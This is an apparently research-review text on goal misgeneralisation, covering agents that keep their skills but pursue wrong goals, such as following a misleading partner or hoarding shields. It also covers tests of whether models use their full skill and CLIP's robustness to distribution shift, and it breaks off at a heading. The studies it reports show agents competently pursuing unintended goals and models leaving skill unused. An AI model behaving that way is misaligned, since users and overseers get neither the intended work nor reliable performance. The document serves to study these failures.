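In the first example, an agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It earns a reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changes from one episode to the next, and a penalty for each wrong visit. During training it often had a partner, a simple program that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route if the partner disappeared. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following despite the penalties and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its observations included its recent rewards.

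The same agent could also fail through lack of skill. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure hurt its score much less, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 here, while following the misleading partner gave the agent a heavily negative score.

Shah and colleagues count this as an example found "in the wild", because other researchers had trained the agent for a study of learning by imitation. That makes it better evidence than a game designed to produce the failure, though Shah and colleagues still had to supply the misleading partner. The agent had also been trained to predict the partner's position. This extra training did not reward the agent for following the partner, but it may have made it easier for the agent to learn from the partner than from the penalties.

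In Monster Gridworld, the shift was to longer episodes. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so shields were useful to an agent trained on episodes of that length. In episodes of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its goal was only partly wrong. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

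In Tree Gridworld the agent caused the shift by getting better at its task. It earns a point for every tree it chops, on a grid with room for 10 trees. With n trees left, the probability that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The probability that a new tree appears is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one and one in a million with none. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more. Once it was competent, it cleared most of its grids completely and earned almost nothing for a long time. It kept learning and eventually left small groups of trees alone. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum probability to zero, the trees never came back. This is a weaker example of a wrong goal than the others, because the agent had no experience of scarcity until it had caused it. But it shows that an agent's own actions can cause a distribution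 shift.

For the linear expressions, Shah and colleagues used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the computer asked for the values of both unknowns before answering. Gopher then asked the right number of questions for expressions with one or three unknowns. But for 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied, even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known.

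This experiment used no reward, and the ten dialogues did not change the model's parameters, so whether they count as training depends on how training is defined. Gopher's competence was also uneven. In one dialogue, it gave −4 as the value of 6 + u when u was −4. It did keep the general routine of asking questions and calculating.

InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting may or may not reflect a faulty reward. When GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, was given the same question about stealing, it continued the text with similar questions, such as how to avoid paying for a car, rather than answering. InstructGPT gave the harmful advice because fine-tuning had made it good at answering questions.

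These examples show that a system can keep its skills and lose the intended goal even when every reward it received was correct, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of the examples to fail, and would like to see estimates of how many fixed features of a training environment cause such a failure when changed. Langosco and colleagues point out that the preconditions are easily met, because almost every real task needs varied training and proxies are common in complex environments. But they add that these conditions only make the failure possible. Whether it occurs depends on which of the available goals a particular network and training method tend to learn.

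### Training history and network size

Since the 2022 experiments of Langosco and colleagues and of Shah and colleagues, other research has studied that tendency directly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in small mazes. They then trained some of the agents in a second stage with a different object. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with colours and shapes that had never been part of any agent's goal.

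Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two objects it had never seen together, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The agent then has an even chance of choosing A if the scores are equal, and a chance of about 88% if A's score is higher by 2. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others.

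Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen in Maze II. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network they used, which earlier research had found to favour shape. The random seed strongly affected results in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, so it isn't safe to generalise from either result.

Early goals also left traces after later training. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows how this can happen. In it, an object's value is the sum of one weight for its colour and one for its shape, and training on an object raises both weights equally until they sum to 1. An agent first trains on a red cross, so "red" and "cross" each get a weight of 0.5. When it then trains on a red diamond, "red" already contributes 0.5, so "red" and "diamond" each rise by only 0.25.

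| Feature | After the red cross | After the red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| diamond | 0 | 0.25 |

This agent would tend to choose a blue cross over a blue diamond, although its most recent training rewarded only diamonds. Brown and Young found that weights from the first stage persisted in their agents, and that a shared feature grew stronger and hindered the learning of the new one. However, the order of the stages explained only a small part of the variation. A version of their model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

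Brown and Young tried only one network design, which had 4.8 million parameters and was trained from random initial values. The agents in the earlier games were also small, and of all these systems only the language models had broad pretraining. In 2022, Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale as an open question. Two searches of online preprints found no experiments that varied network size or pretraining in similar games and mazes.

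## Whether a failure can be assigned to competence or to goal

To say that the *CoinRun* agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, we have to split its behaviour into a goal and a skill at pursuing it. Behaviour alone doesn't determine that split. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for the problem of inferring what people want from what they do, but the argument applies to anything that acts.

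### One behaviour, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy π by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases, so it may plan very well or very badly.

Suppose a robot mouse comes to a fork, with cheese on the left and an empty corner on the right. Its designers want it to reach the cheese, but it goes right. At least three combinations of goal and competence are consistent with this behavior.

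| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Choice | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | right | the goal |
| takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | right | competence |
| goes right whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | right | neither, since it only follows a rule |

The first mouse prefers the corner and gets it. The second prefers the cheese, because 0 is more than −1, but always does the worst it can by its own goal. The third has no preference.

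Watching the mouse at more forks would not resolve the ambiguity. For any policy, however complicated, we can define a reward of 1 for the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 for every other action. The same three kinds of pair then reproduce the policy everywhere. The ambiguity remains even if, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Every reward function fits every policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy.

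Preferring the simplest explanation does not exclude the perverse mouse, far-fetched as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. A program for the perverse pair is the program for the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so it is hardly longer. The rule-follower is the simplest pair that fits, or close to it, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute the policy, and the rule-follower adds only an instruction to ignore the reward.

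A realistic account of a person would probably need a much longer program. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects her less when she buys wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their other simplicity results assume a programming language in which operations such as changing a sign take little code.

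They conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Definition 2.1 contains one such assumption, that an agent acts more or less optimally for its goal, which excludes the perverse mouse from the calculation. The assumption is sensible, but the researchers brought it to the analysis rather than inferring it from the mouse's behaviour.

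### Evidence from outside the behaviour

One commenter under Mikulik's note used this result to question why two kinds of robustness should be a better description than one, if nobody can split a policy into a planner and a reward. A reply said that the split needs additional assumptions or information, and that we have additional information all the time. People can often tell whether a colleague failed through incompetence or because he wanted something else. With a trained model, researchers can change the prompt or fine-tune it and observe how it behaves.

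Changing the prompt and fine-tuning the model provide different kinds of evidence. A prompt is part of a language model's input, so the model's answers to other prompts belong to the same policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows in full. Those answers help only if we make a further assumption, such as that a model that solves a problem under one wording has the skill to solve it under another. Fine-tuning produces a new policy. If fifty examples turned the mouse towards the cheese, and an untrained network needed millions, then most of the necessary skill was probably already in the weights. We could not have learned that from a complete list of the mouse's actions, nor could we have learned what the network computes internally, which researchers can partly measure.

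It is safer to assume that a few examples cannot teach a difficult skill from scratch than to assume that agents act optimally, although the goal is still not mathematically unique.

### Hard cases

Some failures are easy to classify because the goal is written down. The discussion under Mikulik's note describes robots that plan by search and do badly in new surroundings because the search is too weak. Many such planners start from a rough path and improve it in small steps, so they can get stuck if the first path is poor. A delivery robot might halt behind a parked lorry, for example, because every small change to its path looks worse. Its code specifies a reward for delivering parcels, so this is a failure of capability. An observer who saw only the robot's movements and assumed that it planned perfectly would wrongly infer that it was rewarded for standing behind lorries.

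A trained network has no such line of code. Commenters on the same note disagreed about a classifier that mislabels a panda after someone has altered the image to fool it. One called this a pure capability failure, since a classifier doesn't search internally for ways to reach a goal. Another asked why it wasn't a goal failure, if the goal was to classify pandas accurately. A third suggested that the fault might lie in the training objective, which rewarded any feature that predicted the labels, however easy that feature was to disturb. All three were describing the same error and would presumably have agreed about what the classifier does, so calling it a failure of capability or of goal seems to add nothing here.

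In *CoinRun* the label does matter, but the evidence for choosing one is incomplete. The agents' behaviour hardly depended on the coin, so perhaps they never learned to recognise it as something to approach. We could then call this a capability failure, because they lacked the ability to pursue coins. The usual description, that they could cross a level and aimed to reach its end, is more informative because it also predicts that they will dodge the obstacles and where they will finish. But Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that a little tuning would make the agent fetch coins. The agents that learned to fetch them had seen displaced coins throughout training, so their success doesn't show how quickly the original agent could have learned.

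In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese attracts the network more when it looks close.

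They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network (each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers) track the position of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the mouse past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze.

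The network has information about where the cheese is and uses it, so simple blindness is an unlikely explanation. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. Another possibility is that it has one goal, cheese, but registers distant cheese too faintly, in which case the fault lies in perception rather than in the goal. The interventions don't settle which explanation is right. The success of the single high value fits a faint signal. But when Mini and colleagues measured the difference that cheese makes to the whole layer and added it a second time, the network became no more likely to go to the cheese.

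Agents that set their own targets may also aim for situations they can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) describes a small game in which an agent must collect a sword and a shield before it meets a monster, and can't put either down. One component of the agent proposes situations to aim for on the way. If the agent already has the sword, it can no longer reach a situation in which it holds only the shield, but the component may propose one anyway, and the agent may plan around it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) reports that in one set of tests about 5% of the proposed targets were out of reach in this way, and another 3% were situations that could never occur in the game.

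An agent that pursues such a target has a bad goal, but it has also misjudged its own abilities. Zhao points out that judging a target is itself a capability, because it requires knowing whether and how the agent could reach it. He therefore expects a single component that learns to reject impossible targets to reduce both kinds of failure. This is a good reason not to treat the two as independent, but it applies to intermediate targets. The agent's final aim was always to defeat the monster, so it was arguably mistaken only about the means.

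### Two ways to frame the problem

Safety researchers have responded to these difficulties with two framings. The objective-focused framing divides the work into choosing a training objective that would score behaviour correctly in every situation, and making sure that the model pursues that objective, including off-distribution. Hubinger and colleagues' report on learned optimization uses this framing, which requires a definition of a model's objective. One candidate is the behavioural objective, which is the objective that a perfect method of inferring rewards would recover from the model's behaviour.

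Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for that candidate. If the method assumes optimal behaviour, every system is perfectly competent at its own behavioural objective, so nothing counts as a capability failure. The stuck delivery robot, for example, would be competently pursuing the objective of standing still. If we measure competence by the intended objective instead, every capability failure also counts as a goal failure, because an inept system's inferred objective will differ from the intended one. Either way, capability and goal robustness are no longer separate axes. A method that corrected for the system's biases would avoid this, but someone would first have to decide which of its habits are biases and which are odd preferences.

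The generalization-focused framing starts from behaviour and doesn't require the model to have a goal. Its two tasks are to get the desired behaviour in training and to make sure the model never behaves catastrophically elsewhere. Failures lie on a spectrum from inept behaviour to competent but misdirected behaviour. A failure's position on the spectrum still matters because competent failures are generally more dangerous.

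The second framing works better for the hard cases. Under it, the maze network can fall in the middle of the spectrum, and nobody has to decide whether it has two goals or one goal and poor perception. The objective-focused framing has an advantage when a model represents a goal internally and researchers can find it, because they can then use the goal to predict behaviour in untested situations. The standard of "acceptable behaviour everywhere" doesn't allow such predictions by itself. Mini and colleagues' partial success in steering a network using its cheese channels is some reason to keep looking for internal goals.

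### Tests that separate the two failures

A 2021 criterion that doesn't require knowing a model's goal classifies a failure as intent misalignment if the model could understand the request and could have produced a better output. One sign is that an irrelevant change to the prompt improves the result. For example, an image generator may draw better pictures when the prompt mentions a well-known graphics engine. A coding assistant may write a correct function after professional-looking code and a faulty one after a beginner's code, which suggests that it is matching the style of the surrounding code rather than trying to write correct code.

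Improvement after clearer instructions doesn't show that the original failure was one of goal rather than competence, because the model may not have understood the first version. Nor does improvement after fine-tuning on the task's own dataset, because the fine-tuning may have taught the missing skill. On fine-tuning, this criterion is stricter than Shah and colleagues' definition, which accepts improvement after a little fine-tuning as proof of capability. The disagreement is about how much a small dataset can teach. Training a model only on the format of a task is an intermediate case.

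If a different prompt brings out a better answer, the model had the skill, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't show that the model lacked it, because people may not have tried the right one. The model's internal state can sometimes provide evidence too. If the uncertainty in a coding model's predictions reliably indicates where it has written bugs, the model has some of the information it needed to avoid them.

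The proposal to infer a reward from the system's behaviour and train a second system on it has a different weakness. If the inference assumes optimal behaviour, the first system does perfectly on the inferred reward by construction, so the number of training steps the second system needs measures only how hard the behaviour is to learn. This gives a sensible answer for the robot behind the lorry, since a new system would learn to stand still almost at once. But a network that had memorised ten thousand arbitrary moves would count as highly competent, because a second system would take a long time to learn them. The test can therefore suggest how much skill a behaviour requires, but it can't show that the inferred reward is the system's goal.

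More recent work measures skill and its use separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its available skill that a model uses for the goal it has been given:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skill − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated heights when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it took the same care in the full task. Suppose towers built by random choice average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15),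 or about 0.67. A model that estimates heights poorly would still score 1 if its real towers were as tall on average as its simulated ones.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all since superseded, in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable.

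If a model understood how the parts of the task fit together, a low score shows that it left skill unused, but not what it was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to be brief, which would conflict with the careful measuring the task requires. The mouse that ran to the corner would score badly, and so would a mouse that made little effort.

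Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined why a model made individual mistakes. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They also trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Those moves look like capability failures, in which the model headed for the correct goal with a faulty picture of the maze.

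Other mistakes looked more like failures of goal. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some mazes that had no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the instruction to reach the goal square.

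This test comes closer than the others to sorting the errors of a single system into two kinds, but it depends heavily on the probe. The probe identified only about 70% of the squares correctly and tended to blur the positions of the model and the goal. Some wrong moves will also fit an inaccurate map by chance. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity in one layer at a time, its moves did not change, so the map the probe reconstructs may not be the one the model uses to choose them.

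## How far pretraining closed the older robustness gaps

Capability failures still occur, as in Arghal and colleagues' mazes, but a commenter on Mikulik's 2019 note expected scale to remove them. If the commenter was right, robustness gaps should have closed as models and training sets grew. Image classification is a good place to check because researchers have evaluated hundreds of models on the same shifted test sets.

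### Accuracy on the line

Older theory said little about how much accuracy a given model would lose under a shift. A typical guarantee was

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where f is the model, D the training distribution, D′ the shifted one and d a measure of the distance between them. If that distance is 0.3, a model that is right 80% of the time on ordinary data could score anything from 50% to 100% on shifted data. A better model could easily do worse than a weaker one.

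In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. One plot showed 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and tested on a newly collected version of it. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in their shifted accuracy. Simple methods from before deep learning, such as copying the label of the most similar training picture, lay on the same line as modern networks. Training longer, changing the network's size or using a random subset of the training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

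Effective robustness is a model's height above this line. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, compares it with ResNet-101, a standard network. Both score 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of ImageNet's test set, ResNet-101 scores 64.3% and CLIP scores 70.1%. Standard models hardly deviate from the trend here, so the line must pass close to ResNet-101's score. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would score 76.2%. CLIP is about 5.8 points above the trend and 6.1 points below that score, so it has closed roughly half of the gap.

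The trends are straightest when both axes use a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model that produces such a line. Two classes of examples form two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a linear classifier has to separate them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also displaces their centres along a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction has almost nothing to do with the direction the classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly matters. The result is

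Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc_D)

Suppose α/γ is 0.7. A classifier that is 84.1% accurate on ordinary data then gets 75.8% on shifted data, and one that is 97.7% accurate gets 91.9%. The better classifier loses less accuracy (5.8 points instead of 8.3), although both are on the line and have no effective robustness. Scale can therefore make a model more competent off-distribution just by making it more accurate in general, which also counts as progress on capability failures.

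Higher ordinary accuracy does not always mean higher accuracy after a shift. In the tumour-detection task from *WILDS*, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant input features can make models with better ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift.

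### The outlook in 2020

Shortly before CLIP, the prospects for rising above the line looked poor. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, and 86 of the models used some method intended to make them robust. These methods often helped with synthetic shifts, in which experimenters alter existing pictures, for example by adding noise or blur. They gave little or no help with most natural shifts, which use unaltered pictures from a different source. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness to altered pictures correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a natural shift.

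More varied training data was the only thing that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above the ImageNet-V2 trend, while one trained on 300 million pictures Google had collected scored 0.2 points below it. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Taori and colleagues concluded that even 1,000 times more data was far from closing the gaps and that new algorithmic ideas would probably be necessary.

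### CLIP against a standard network

CLIP overturned that forecast within a year. It was trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). During training, it had to pick which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a given picture. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the best match. Researchers can therefore test it without training it on the test's own labelled examples, which they call zero-shot use.

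OpenAI compared a zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ordinary photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs collected in a similar way | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
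| ObjectNet | objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that an earlier network got wrong | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The trend predicts the same shifted accuracy for two models with the same ordinary accuracy, so the last column is roughly the difference in their effective robustness.

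The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is probably the least informative. That test set contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the closely related ResNet-101 was likely to do badly on it. Taori and colleagues had already found that once models were more accurate than the ResNet-50, each further point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ordinary photographs, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because ImageNet-R has only 200 categories to ImageNet's 1,000 and so gives the model fewer wrong answers to choose from. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch keep all the categories and allow a fairer comparison. CLIP closed about half of the gap on ImageNet-V2 and about two-thirds of the gap on ImageNet-Sketch, where the drop from ordinary accuracy shrank from 51.0 points to 16.0. Both gains were very large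 by the standards of 2020.

### What produced the gain

CLIP differed from a standard network in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training pictures, their source, the use of captions in training, the wording of the test phrases, and the contrastive loss, a training rule that pulls matching picture-caption pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

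The earlier experiments with random subsets of the training data had already ruled out the number of pictures.

To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks to match the photographs with this text and others to predict the usual category labels. Both kinds followed about the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from CLIP's pretrained text component raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

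The wording of the test phrases affected accuracy in more than a hundred trials. Some wordings seemed to increase effective robustness, but only because they lowered the model's accuracy, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone produced little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the source of its pictures. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. A model trained on it in the same way as CLIP scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted test sets. They then pretrained a network on the pictures without any text and fine-tuned it on about 1.7 million of them, which a program had labeled by searching the captions for category names. This network scored 35.7% and 18.8%, and its effective robustness was similar.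 With or without a language component, models trained on the Flickr collection were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet.

These models were much less accurate than CLIP, and nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on CLIP's private training set. Still, the controlled comparisons are good evidence that the training images produced the gain in robustness. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the images' diversity. On that account, captions helped only indirectly, because developers who can train on captions don't need to label each image by hand and so can collect a much wider range of images.

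### Did the model extrapolate, or did the data include the shift?

Diverse training data could help in two ways. A model trained on objects in many forms might learn features that also work in a style absent from its training data, which would be real extrapolation. Or the web may contain plenty of sketches and cartoons, in which case ImageNet-Sketch was off-distribution for ResNet-101 but not for CLIP. The mathematical model of the two clouds allows for the second explanation. A classifier stays on the line there because it was trained without information about the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining data can contain that information, which may put a pretrained model above the line.

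Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, call it a "naive assumption" that a large and varied dataset will make all future data in-distribution. Their counterexample was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CLIP read printed text quite well but recognised only 88% of the digits, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI cites this as an example of poor generalisation to images that the pretraining data did not cover.

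Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether close matches between training and test images explained CLIP's results. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own images were. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy, so CLIP had not just memorised near-copies of the test images.

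But removing near-copies of test images doesn't remove their style from the training data. If the test includes a sketch of a violin, this procedure would delete very similar sketches of violins but might leave thousands of sketches of other things. A model trained on the rest could still learn how sketches depict objects. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore divided pictures from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, by style into natural images and renditions.

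When models were tested on renditions such as paintings and cartoons, training on a small number of renditions helped more than training on a much larger number of natural images. This suggests that a good part of CLIP's advantage comes from having the right style in its training data. However, models that had trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. These models must have learned something from the natural images that carried over to renditions, even though it was not enough by itself.

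The evidence therefore favours a mixed explanation, in which broad experience makes a new style easy to learn and the model then learns it from a modest amount of data in that style. The distinction does not matter for sorting ordinary web pictures, since the model is competent either way, but it does matter for predicting what a model will do with data its developers did not collect.

### What fine-tuning takes away

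Companies often adapt a pretrained model to their own task, but CLIP is robust partly because it hasn't been adapted this way. OpenAI suspected that standard models get inflated scores by learning the peculiarities of a benchmark. Its researchers tested this by training a simple classifier on CLIP's features, using ImageNet's labelled pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets did not improve. On the plot, the model moved right but not up, so it was less far above the rising trend.

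Miller and colleagues found some support for the same suspicion. When they tested networks trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures, the results followed a new line, closer to the diagonal but still below it, so the newly collected pictures also seem to be somewhat harder for current methods. Fine-tuning ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 or on satellite images made them more accurate on both ordinary and shifted data, but they fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch.

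On photographs from wildlife cameras, fine-tuned networks did follow a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining might help with a camera in a new position because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from above. This conjecture fits the idea that pretraining helps most when its data contain the kind of variation that the shift brings.

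More pretraining data doesn't necessarily protect a model from this loss. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning reduced off-distribution accuracy more for a model pretrained on LAION-2B, which has about two billion pictures, than for one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examined 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet and found none more than 1.8 points above the trend on ImageNet-V2.

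### Tests made to be unfamiliar

These CLIP results are now old, and recent models have little room left to improve on some of the tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe in *LAION-C* that scores on ImageNet-era test sets are levelling off near the top, but consider it unclear whether newer models generalise better or have met the same distortions in training. Researchers still use the old test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A as its natural distribution shifts. A high score on them today is good evidence that a model can handle sketches and paintings, but weak evidence that it can handle anything new.

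Earlier evidence suggested that CLIP's gains did not extend to every shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on its other tests. We would expect this if much of the robustness came from web pictures, since people post many drawings online but few deliberately corrupted pictures.

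Li and colleagues tried to test models on unfamiliar images again. They designed six new kinds of distortion that should be off-distribution even for a model trained on a web-scale dataset such as LAION. The models they tested, including Gemini and GPT-4o, had considerable difficulty with them. Newer models have since replaced both, so the scores are limited evidence about current systems. They do show that a model with nearly perfect results on the older shifts could still lose a good deal of accuracy on new ones. Li and colleagues also tested human observers, because a strong distortion can hide an object from people too, in which case the loss of accuracy isn't necessarily a fault in the model.

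Recognising distorted pictures is a narrow skill, and safety researchers are concerned with systems that act. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of the environments, but the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model at the time of release scored 0.50%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under like-for-like conditions in September. It scored 99.9% the same day with different supporting software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

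The models of March 2026 had trained on enormous amounts of data, so their score of 0.50% is strong evidence that pretraining had not yet made models competent in unfamiliar settings. The rise over the next six months is equally strong evidence that they were not stuck, but its cause is ambiguous, as it was for CLIP's success with sketches. GPT-6 Astra may be better at handling new situations in general, or its developers may have trained it on similar tasks, as the format had been public since March. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows that a low score can be partly due to the software around a model rather than the model's own skill.

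Scale has nearly erased the older robustness gaps for drawings, paintings and other kinds of picture that are common on the web, at least when nobody has fine-tuned the model on something narrower. Models still tend to do badly at first when researchers build a test that existing training data doesn't cover, but later models often catch up quickly. Anyone relying on scale to repair capability failures can reasonably assume that any particular failure will probably not last long once people know about it, but not that a model will be competent the first time it meets a new kind of situation.

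## Why pretraining helps with unfamiliar inputs and not with biased training data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 fine-tuned models with the trend set by 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch, meaning from random initial weights. None of the 55 scored more than 1.8 points above the trend on ImageNet-V2, but some scored well above it on ImageNet-Sketch. The largest of the 55 had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned pictures, so a lack of scale does not seem to explain its poor result on ImageNet-V2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain the difference between the two datasets with the rule of thumb that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data but does not correct biases in the data used for fine-tuning.

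### Two kinds of shift

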